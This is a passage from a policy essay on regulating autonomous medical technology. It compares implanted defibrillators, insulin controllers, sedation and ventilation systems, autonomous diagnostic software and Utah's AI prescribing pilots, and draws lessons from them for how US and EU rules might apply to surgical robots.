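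Insisting on human control can also harm patients. If a weakened artery in the brain bursts, a robot working inside the blood vessels might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could review its plan. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss letting such a robot start by default, with a short time for the surgeon to veto the action. They also consider removing the veto for a few narrowly defined emergency tasks, which they call "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place between levels 3 and 4 on Yang's scale. No surgical robot had reached that level when they wrote. They would justify removing the veto by comparing the robot's results with those of surgeons, so the case for safety would no longer depend on a supervisor.

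## Implants, pumps and other devices that treat without waiting for a clinician

US regulators already allow some machines to choose and deliver a treatment without a clinician's supervision. The FDA has approved implanted defibrillators, which can shock the heart wherever the patient is, and insulin pumps that adjust the dose overnight. A robot that operates on soft tissue shares only some of the properties that made these devices acceptable.

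### Defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire leading into the heart. The FDA granted the first one premarket approval in 1985. The device measures the heart's electrical signal and times the gaps between beats. If enough beats come faster than a rate the doctor has programmed, it classifies the rhythm as dangerous. Depending on its settings, it may first pace the heart a little faster than the abnormal rhythm, which often ends the rhythm painlessly, and give a shock if pacing fails.

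The doctor's settings limit when the ICD acts, and the device stops after a fixed number of shocks in one episode. Surgical teams often turn off the shocks during an operation because an ICD can mistake interference from electric cutting tools for a dangerous rhythm.

A person whose ventricles are fibrillating faints within seconds and usually dies within minutes, so an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) that waited for a clinician's approval would be useless. The MADIT-II trial (2002) randomised 1,232 patients whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the patients with an ICD died, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

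ICDs also deliver many unnecessary treatments. In MADIT-II, about one in nine patients with an ICD received at least one unnecessary shock. A later trial of 1,500 patients, MADIT-RIT (2012), tested settings that made the device slower to act. When doctors programmed it to treat only heart rates of 200 beats a minute or more, unnecessary treatment fell by about three-quarters and deaths roughly halved. Regulators had accepted a device with a high error rate because an unnecessary shock is much less likely to kill a patient than untreated ventricular fibrillation.

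Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), which score high on autonomy for their analysis of the heart rhythm, make a similar decision. If the software cannot get a clear signal, it withholds the shock and prompts the rescuer to continue. Engineers can test the software on recorded heart rhythms that experts have labelled. In the Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004), 30 people survived out of 128 cardiac arrests at sites where volunteers had AEDs, compared with 15 out of 107 at sites where volunteers could give only CPR.

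For decades, automated external defibrillators (AEDs) reached the US market through 510(k) clearance. In 2015 the FDA began to require premarket approval, a stricter process, after about 72,000 malfunction reports in under ten years and 111 recalls. Many of the faults were in components and manufacturing, not in the device's decision to shock.

### Insulin delivery

Insulin controllers help treat people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes low glucose, which in severe cases leads to seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death. An insulin pump delivers a steady background supply and larger doses for meals.

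Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercially approved hybrid closed-loop system, automates only the background supply of insulin. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), a sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and sends a reading to the pump every five minutes. The software raises, lowers or stops the background insulin to bring glucose towards 120 mg/dL, or 150 mg/dL during exercise. The wearer still orders the dose for each meal and decides whether to take any extra dose the software recommends to correct high glucose. The pump therefore combines unsupervised autonomy for background insulin with a human in the loop for corrections.

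The pump switches to a fixed background rate of insulin, called Safe Basal, if no sensor reading has arrived for more than five minutes, if the sensor disagrees with a finger-prick test, or if the pump detects that the wearer is getting too much or too little insulin. The wearer then has 90 minutes to fix the problem before the pump returns to manual mode.

A two-hour interruption in insulin delivery is unlikely to cause significant ketoacidosis, even if the pump stops by mistake when glucose is already high, according to the copy of the FDA's original review in Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*.

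The FDA granted the system premarket approval on 28 September 2016, 103 days after the filing date. In the supporting trial, 94 adults and 30 adolescents used the system for three months, with no control group. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that their time in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* notes that the trial's design limits conclusions about effectiveness.

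None of the 124 people in the trial had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, but by the formula used earlier for surgical robots, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 2.4% every three months. The FDA dealt with this uncertainty partly by restricting use. It approved the system only for people aged 14 and over and required a warning against use in children under seven or anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day. It also ordered a one-year controlled study after approval. In 2018 it extended the approval to children aged 7 to 13, after a further study of 105 children that covered this age group.

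In December 2019 the FDA granted De Novo classification to Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, after a randomised trial that followed 168 people for six months. The decision created a class II category for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. Control-IQ has more autonomy than the 670G, because it can give correction doses without asking the wearer (Innolitics, *Control-IQ Technology*), but the FDA put it in a lower risk class.

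The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the special controls that made this possible. Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the intended users, a human factors study and proof that treatment stays safe if the connection between devices fails. The controller must record its commands, malfunctions and alarms. The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after sale to look for rare harms.

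The category covers only the controller. The controller takes readings from a glucose sensor and sends commands to a pump, both of which the FDA must normally have cleared under their own regulations. A manufacturer can therefore rely on known standards for both devices and concentrate on the dosing decision.

Later controllers can use Control-IQ's category to get 510(k) clearance, as Medtronic's SmartGuard controller did on 29 August 2025. On the same day, the FDA approved Medtronic's complete MiniMed 780G system for a new use through the stricter route, as a supplement to the 2016 PMA, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025). Medtronic's *FDA Clears MiniMed™ 780G System to Enable Integration with the Instinct Sensor* (2025) explains that the clearance lets the controller work with a sensor made by Abbott and the approval covers type 2 diabetes.

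Innolitics' *SmartGuard technology; Predictive Low Glucose technology* describes a clearance that Medtronic obtained without new clinical studies, using data from its earlier PMA submissions.

Much of the evidence on Control-IQ came after the change of class. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found that users spent 11.75 percentage points more of their time in the target range. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* found a similar improvement in more than 9,000 users. That analysis included only people with a full year of data, so it left out anyone who stopped using the system early.

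### SEDASYS

SEDASYS, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave the sedative propofol to adults during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. Propofol works quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. Under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it. The manufacturer wanted SEDASYS to let the doctors and nurses who perform these examinations give propofol without an anaesthetist.

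The machine measured blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, blood pressure and the heart's electrical signal. It also tested whether the patient could respond, by vibrating a handpiece and prompting the patient to squeeze it. The clinician chose the dose. The machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only the clinician could request more. Its fallback was therefore to stop the drug, after which the patient would normally wake within minutes.

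In a randomised trial of 1,000 patients, 5.8% of those sedated with SEDASYS had adverse events, compared with 8.7% of those who received the usual sedatives. An FDA advisory panel voted eight to two for approval in 2009, but the agency refused it in 2010. The company appealed, and the FDA granted premarket approval in 2013. The approval covered only light to moderate sedation of relatively healthy adults, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available.

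Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because of poor sales. The conditions of approval probably contributed, since a hospital still needed an anaesthetist nearby and could not use the machine for the deeper sedation that many US doctors prefer. Surgical robots could have the same problem if a hospital must buy the robot and keep a surgeon beside it.

### Closed-loop ventilation and anaesthesia

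Closed-loop ventilators and anaesthesia machines also work near a clinician, usually with supervised autonomy. SmartCare, made by the German company Dräger, helps wean patients off a ventilator. It measures breathing rate, the volume of each breath and exhaled carbon dioxide, and adjusts how much the ventilator helps. When the patient needs little help, SmartCare tests whether they could manage without the ventilator and reports the result to staff. If the patient stops breathing, the ventilator switches to backup ventilation.

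Trials of SmartCare have had mixed results. In a European trial of 144 patients (2006), it cut the median time to wean patients from the ventilator from five days to three. An Australian trial of 102 patients (2008) found no clear advantage, perhaps because experienced nurses were already managing weaning well, which left less room for improvement.

An anaesthesia machine can adjust its supply of oxygen and anaesthetic gas to reach concentrations that the clinician sets for the patient's exhaled breath. The FDA approved GE HealthCare's version through a premarket approval application (PMA) in 2022, even though an anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout. Ordinary ventilators are class II devices in the United States, so the presence of a clinician does not determine which regulatory route a device takes.

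Other systems give propofol according to brain activity measured on the scalp. In an Indian trial of 242 patients (2016), one such system kept the measure near its target for 81% of the time under anaesthesia, compared with 55% under manual control. The trial showed better control of the signal, which may or may not improve recovery.

The FDA is working with the US Air Force on closed-loop ventilation and with the Navy's research office on automated critical care, according to Agler. A specialist may not be available where these systems are used, so the standard of care they have to improve on is lower.

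### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop control

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes the information the agency wants about devices that measure a bodily variable and adjust a drug, gas, fluid or form of energy to control it. The recommendations are not binding and do not determine a device's class.

A device's sensor often measures a proxy for what the device controls. A clip on a newborn's finger or foot, for example, estimates the oxygen in arterial blood, and may be less accurate when oxygen is low. The FDA asks manufacturers to measure such errors, along with delays, drift and interference. A sensor accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough for a controller, because the controller changes treatment without anyone checking the reading.

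The FDA suggests limiting the dose a controller can deliver, how fast the dose can change and the total delivered over time. The total should include any drug that the body has not yet responded to, or the controller may keep adding more while the first dose is still taking effect. An anaesthesia machine should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the proportion in air.

If a sensor comes loose, the device might fall back to a fixed rate and alert the user. The manufacturer has to consider how quickly the user can react and what information the user needs to take over, such as how much drug the patient has already received.

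**Simulated patients.** Engineers can represent a patient with equations that predict, for instance, how blood pressure responds to a drug. They then vary the equations to represent different patients, or changes in one patient, and add faults such as a lost signal. They can also connect the real pump to the simulated patient. The test model generally differs from the one used to design the controller and is often more detailed. The manufacturer should check the test model's predictions against independent data. Such tests can supplement animal and clinical studies or replace some of them.

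A closed-loop device can hide that a patient is getting worse. If a patient is bleeding, for example, a controller may keep their blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The low-pressure alarm never sounds, so the staff may not notice the bleeding. The FDA therefore wants the device to show how much treatment it is giving and to warn the user when it nears its limits. If safety depends on the user stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that users do so. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions.

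A robot that sews bowel falls outside the guidance because it does not control a bodily variable, but the questions about fallback and awareness would still be useful. The guidance is less helpful for learned policies. It calls for a description of the model and its training data, but it gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and refers manufacturers to the agency.

### Comparing these devices with a surgical robot

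The table compares four of these devices with a hypothetical robot that uses a learned policy to clip and cut the tubes of the gallbladder.

| Device | What it measures | What it can do | Fallback | If it does nothing | If it acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implanted defibrillator** | Heart's electrical signal | Pace or shock | Keep monitoring | Patient may die within minutes | Painful shock, rarely lasting harm |
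| **Insulin controller** | Glucose | Give more, less or no insulin | Fixed background rate | Glucose may drift over hours | Low glucose, treatable if someone notices in time |
| **SEDASYS** | Oxygen, breathing, circulation, responsiveness | Reduce or stop the drug, give more oxygen | Stop the drug | Patient may become too deeply sedated | Patient may wake too early |
| **Weaning ventilator** | Breathing and carbon dioxide | Give more or less help | Backup ventilation | Patient may stay on the ventilator longer | Patient may tire, staff can restore support |
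| **Gallbladder robot** | Camera images, arm positions | Move, grip, clip or cut anywhere within reach | Depends on the moment | Surgeon can do the task | Possible permanent injury |

An insulin controller receives one main number and changes one dose, so engineers can test it across the whole range of glucose levels and cap the dose. A surgical robot guided by a camera has far more information to interpret, and the same movement of a cutting tool can be right or disastrous depending on what is beneath it. Limiting the robot's force or speed makes it safer but doesn't help it distinguish the bile duct from other tubes.

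A surgical robot would need a different safe state to fall back on at each stage of the task, and at some stages it would need a surgeon within seconds. If it stops after placing its clips, the patient remains stable while a surgeon takes over. If it stops with an artery half cut, the patient may bleed. Stopping with a needle through the bowel is safer, but someone still has to finish the join. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by letting the robot start a cut only when it can also control the likely bleeding.

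Closed-loop control works largely because the next action can correct the last one. If an insulin controller gives slightly too much, the next few readings show glucose falling and it gives less. A robot that holds tissue can correct itself in the same way, and a surgeon can remove a badly placed stitch, but a robot that cuts the wrong duct can't correct the mistake with its next cut.

The harm from not acting is the best argument for letting a defibrillator treat a patient without waiting for a clinician, but the weakest for letting most surgical robots act on their own. During planned surgery, a surgeon is already in the room and can operate by hand, so the robot has to be better than the surgeon, or make good surgery available to more patients, to justify its risks. The harm from not acting would matter more on a battlefield, or if a patient were bleeding faster than a surgeon could respond.

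Having outcomes that researchers could observe often did more to make these devices easier to evaluate than large trials did. The first hybrid insulin system had data from only 124 people, but a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. In MADIT-II, nearly one in five patients without a defibrillator died, so a trial of 1,232 people could detect that the device reduced deaths. Bile duct injuries are far too rare for a trial of that size to detect a reduction.

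Insulin pumps act without a clinician, but the wearer is usually awake and involved. Wearers of the 670G pump count carbohydrates, test their blood and respond to alarms. An anaesthetised patient can do none of this, so without a supervising surgeon, no one could notice a problem with the cut.

### Whether surgery could follow insulin

The bone-milling surgical robot ROBODOC similarly moved from the PMA route to a 510(k). But it follows a surgeon's plan, whereas an insulin controller chooses each dose.

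A soft-tissue robot could plausibly start with a narrow PMA, as the 670G did. The approval might cover one task in patients with ordinary anatomy, with a surgeon present and a compulsory registry. If the results were good, the FDA could create a class II category with special controls for that task. Holding tissue seems to be a better candidate than cutting, because the robot can correct its grip and usually let go safely. Stitching might follow if surgeons could reliably test each join for leaks before finishing the operation.

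An autonomous robot that cuts near a bile duct or major artery would be much harder to move to class II. The FDA was able to set standards for glucose sensors because manufacturers can compare the sensors' readings with a laboratory measurement. No equally simple test shows whether a camera system has recognised a duct hidden under fat, though surgeons could label images or check the anatomy after dissection. Manufacturers would also need years of pooled injury data.

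The FDA created the insulin category only about three years after the first PMA, but a similar category for surgery would probably take longer because surgery's worst errors are rarer and harder to correct. A lighter regulatory route might not last, as the FDA's decision on AEDs shows, and it might not apply outside the United States, since the European Union puts closed-loop systems in its top risk class.

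## Software that diagnoses or prescribes without a clinician

Implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps deliver a treatment that a doctor has already chosen for the patient. Other software diagnoses the disease or writes the prescription itself, which is closer to what a surgical robot would do if it decided which tube to clip. Whether such software needs the FDA's permission depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis for its output.

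### When advice counts as a device

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. A program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
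2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, whether the FDA regulates a program depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis for its suggestions. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may fall outside the FDA's control, but one that gives only the drug's name does not. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a program does not become a device because a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the reasons.

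The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under the old version, exempt software had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

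The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. The 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Time pressure now comes under the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider the level of automation there too. This seems more sensible, because a doctor with only seconds to act cannot review the software's reasons, however clearly they are displayed. A surgeon supervising a fast robot has the same problem.

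The exemption rarely applies to surgical robots. Software that interprets the camera image fails the first criterion even if a surgeon checks every suggestion. Software that advises patients directly fails the third, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images. The FDA granted it De Novo classification as a class II device 89 days after the company applied.

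A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and, if not, prompts staff to retake them. A second checks for signs of disease, such as tiny bleeds, and combines them into a single result. The result is either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the software has not found it and the patient should be screened again later.

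*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded those images without seeing the software's results.

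The software and the experts could both grade 819 participants. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The researchers had recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. After correcting for this, they estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

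An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Like the STAR suturing robot, IDx-DR did worse outside the laboratory, partly because clinic staff took poorer pictures than experts and partly because the trial compared it with a more demanding standard. It still did well compared with eye specialists, who had detected between 33% and 73% of cases when examining patients directly in three earlier studies.

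The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400, according to Innolitics' copy of the decision, *IDx-DR*. The software does not look for other eye diseases. In the trial, it gave a negative result to six people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

The special controls for the new category require the manufacturer to measure accuracy under realistic conditions and to show how much results vary between users and cameras. The manufacturer must also provide a training programme, test whether it works, and specify in advance which software changes could significantly affect safety. The label must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis.

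IDx-DR missed about one in eight cases of retinopathy, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a surgical robot. The FDA accepted it because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients are supposed to have repeat screenings. If each screening were independent, the software would miss the same patient twice in a row about 1.6% of the time. In practice it may miss the same eye again for the same reason, but the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse, and IDx-DR caught all 16 participants with the most advanced form.

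The FDA does not publish a count of autonomous diagnostic devices, and its public list of AI-enabled devices does not sort them by whether a clinician has to review the result. For diabetic eye disease, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database in May 2026 showed five later clearances in IDx-DR's category, from three companies, including the maker of IDx-DR. Another of the three makes AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022 with the same limits on patients and camera as IDx-DR, according to Innolitics. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

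*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, notes that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, an arrangement the review calls exceptional. The company can probably afford to do this because it knows the system's error rate from a trial and a missed case seldom causes immediate harm.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions in Europe

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European certificate in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reports the rest.

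Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on existing X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Of the 1,100 that specialists judged abnormal, ChestLink flagged 1,090 (99.1%), whereas radiologists had noted an abnormality in only 72% in their original reports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who may leave out findings that do not matter for the patient's treatment.

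Because of this caution, ChestLink would have cleared only 130 X-rays, about 8.5% of the total. Ten of those were abnormal, one of them critically so. One in 13 of the "normal" reports would therefore have been wrong, despite a sensitivity of 99.1%, because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in this group were abnormal. The proportion of wrong reports would be lower in a healthier population.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin lesions taken through a magnifying lens. The National Health Service uses it for urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and some hospitals let it discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist reviewing the photographs. It cannot assess some lesions, such as those under a nail or on scarred skin. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, recommended DERM for three years while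 hospitals collect more evidence. NICE thought it could roughly halve the number of urgently referred patients who need to see a dermatologist, but found little evidence on how well it works on black or brown skin.

Skin Analytics says DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. Such figures depend heavily on how rare melanoma is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, and a program wrongly clears two of them and correctly clears half of the other 980. Then 490 of its 492 clearances would be right, or 99.6%, even though it missed a tenth of the melanomas.

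A surgical robot could use ChestLink's approach and operate alone only when the anatomy is clearly normal. But ChestLink can set aside a doubtful X-ray at no risk to the patient, whereas a robot might not detect unusual anatomy until halfway through the operation.

### Prescriptions in Utah

To let software prescribe, Utah suspends state rules for one company at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs an agreement with the company, and the state's licensing division has to approve it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

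In the first pilot, Utah residents have been able since January 2026 to ask a chatbot made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs.

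In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only a few low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. Fixed rules make it refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

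In each pilot, physicians check less as the software builds up a record. The table shows the stages for three companies.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Repeat prescriptions | Repeat prescriptions | New acne prescriptions |
| **Physician approves each one first** | Until 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| **Physician reviews afterwards** | 10% sample | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
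| **Long-term checks** | Random sample | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) is the source of the figures for Nolla. The Utah office describes the last stage differently, as a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. It also says two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and the software must agree with them at least 95% of the time and never miss a fixed rule before the company can apply to move to the next stage. A serious adverse event returns the whole system to full review.

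Utah tightened Doctronic's terms during the pilot. Originally, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough to leave the first stage. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards a riskier one.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every request, so this period did not test the software alone. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the chatbot. The State of Utah presented early data showing that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

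That comparison is useful because doctors often disagree. But the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in a letter to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe. Most renewals are easy, and a program can agree with doctors on nearly all of them while missing the rare patient whose medicine has become dangerous. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. The college opposes renewals without a physician's prior approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

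The licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news, and eleven of its members asked the state to stop the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family doctor, pointed out that the pilot's list of medicines included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Utah did not stop the pilot, but has since removed two medicines from the list and set up a working group with the board to review new proposals.

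### Device or medical practice

Utah treats these programs as a matter of medical practice, which states regulate. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's software also meets the FDA's definition of a device. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said that software that renews prescriptions is in effect practising medicine and would normally come under state regulation, according to AI News' *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*. He added that the FDA could choose not to act even if it had the authority.

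The FDA has not settled the matter. In July 2026 a spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's agreements suspend only state rules, so they would not protect a company if the FDA acted against it.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

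Surgical robots have avoided this conflict because a licensed surgeon makes the medical decisions. A robot that decided for itself whether a piece of bowel was healthy enough to join would be a device and, arguably, a practitioner. Unlike Doctronic, its maker could not plausibly claim that the robot was only practising medicine, because a machine that cuts tissue is a device. The FDA would certainly be involved, but it is less clear who would judge the robot's competence as a surgeon.

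In Utah, software issues each prescription under the licence of a physician, who in the later stages may not see it until afterwards, or at all. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but the physician may be blamed for a mistake they had no chance to catch.

### Licensing a machine

Yang and colleagues proposed licensing robots at level 5 of their scale, and possibly level 4, in addition to FDA certification, but did not work out the details. Bressman and three co-authors have since done so for generative AI, in a 2025 article summarised by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The software would first have to pass tests for each of its claimed skills, and then work under supervision at selected hospitals, much like a doctor in training. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would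 decide whether to use it, and a board could suspend the licence. Under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for errors, but the developer would become liable as the software's autonomy increased.

Some of this would suit surgical robots well. Hospitals already decide which operations each surgeon may perform, and they could do the same for a robot. A hospital whose surgeons see many inflamed gallbladders might allow the robot only in simpler cases.

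Examinations are a weaker part of the idea. In an interview with Penn LDI, a researcher named Bergman proposes that clinical AI should score at least as well as the median human candidate on the US medical licensing examinations. Bressman considers such tests no longer meaningful, because software can answer the questions well and still behave unpredictably with real patients. We can learn something about a human doctor from an examination partly because we know a lot about what else a person who passes it can do. A surgical robot would have to be judged mainly on its practical training.

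Supervised practice has limits too. A licensing board would need more evidence about a robot than about a new surgeon, because a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients, whereas every robot running the same software shares the same flaw. It may therefore be fair to require proof that a robot's bile duct injury rate is below 0.3%, even though no surgeon has to prove this before getting a licence.

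*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the Bressman proposal, raises the practical objections that it may be hard to say who is responsible for a licensed system and that regulators may lack the expertise to judge it. State medical boards consist mostly of doctors, who may know little about testing a learned policy. Fifty boards could also reach different decisions about the same robot. Bressman and colleagues would leave assessment before sale with the FDA and create a federal board to coordinate the states.

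The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a template from a think tank that favours medical AI, would set up a state board of technologists and clinicians. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do. Its membership and voting rule could make it difficult for the board to respond to early signs of harm.

Licensing makes the most sense for a system that does many different things. Bressman argues that the FDA's methods work for narrow tools, whose performance researchers can measure on a limited set of tasks, but not for software that can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients. A robot that only sews bowel is a narrow tool, and special controls could probably cover it. A licence would make more sense for a robot that could perform whole operations and decide when to change the plan.

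### Loosening review for a surgical task

Utah's stages could still be a useful model for a robot with a narrow task. The table adapts them to a hypothetical robot that sews bowel, using Nolla's patient numbers only as an illustration.

| Stage | Patients | During sewing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | First 100 | Surgeon approves each stitch | Surgeon tests the join, and two others review the recording |
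| **2** | 101 to 500 | Surgeon watches and can stop the robot | Surgeon tests the join, and another reviews the recording |
| **3** | After 500 | Surgeon stays in the room but need not watch every stitch | Surgeon tests every join, and others review a sample of recordings |

The main difference from Utah is that a surgeon stays throughout the operation. If Nolla's software prescribes the wrong cream, a physician who notices the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. Reviewing a recording of an operation the next day may help later patients, but it is too late to stop a needle from injuring an artery. The surgeon therefore checks the finished join instead of each stitch, while there is still time to redo a bad one.

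With about 20 stitches per join, the first stage would give reviewers about 2,000 decisions to approve or reject. They should judge these independently, so the manufacturer can compare how often surgeons disagree with the robot and how often they disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies for the same comparison. Rare errors could still go unnoticed. Even if none of the 400 patients in the second stage had a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

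Leaks would be easier to count, because several percent of joins in the lower bowel leak even when surgeons sew them. However, a leak may not appear until days after the operation, so a hospital could not move to the next stage immediately after operating on its hundredth patient.

Doctronic's revised terms suggest that a surgical robot should advance through the stages separately for each task. Sewing 500 joins well would be no evidence that it could clip an artery. After a serious injury at one hospital, every robot with the same software should also return to the first stage, at least until the manufacturer finds the cause.

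Utah's office says it is less willing to test software where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That rule also supports starting with robots that hold tissue and leaving cutting until last. The FDA could require such stages in a clinical trial or as a condition of approval, but a state alone could not authorise them because it cannot waive federal device law.

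## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

A US manufacturer cannot tell from published rules alone when added autonomy will subject a robot to a stricter regulatory route. European Union law is somewhat clearer, because it puts a device in the highest risk class if the device itself diagnoses the patient and treats accordingly. It is debatable whether a surgical robot that chooses its own actions meets that description.

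An annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, contains the rules for sorting devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. A manufacturer must consider every rule that fits the device's intended purpose and use the strictest classification that results. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, explains the rules with examples in its *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what a rule means.

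### Energy and software

Rule 9 covers powered devices that treat patients by delivering energy to the body. They are in class IIa, or in class IIb if the energy is potentially hazardous given its nature, its density and where it is applied. The guidance's examples are powered drills for class IIa, and surgical lasers and electrosurgical generators for class IIb.

Under Rule 9, a robot's class does not depend on whether the surgeon or the robot directs the energy. According to the guidance, the manufacturer's design precautions do not affect the class either, because the hazard depends on the type of technology and its use on the patient. A software barrier around an artery would make a robot safer without lowering its class, and the same is probably true of requiring the surgeon's approval.

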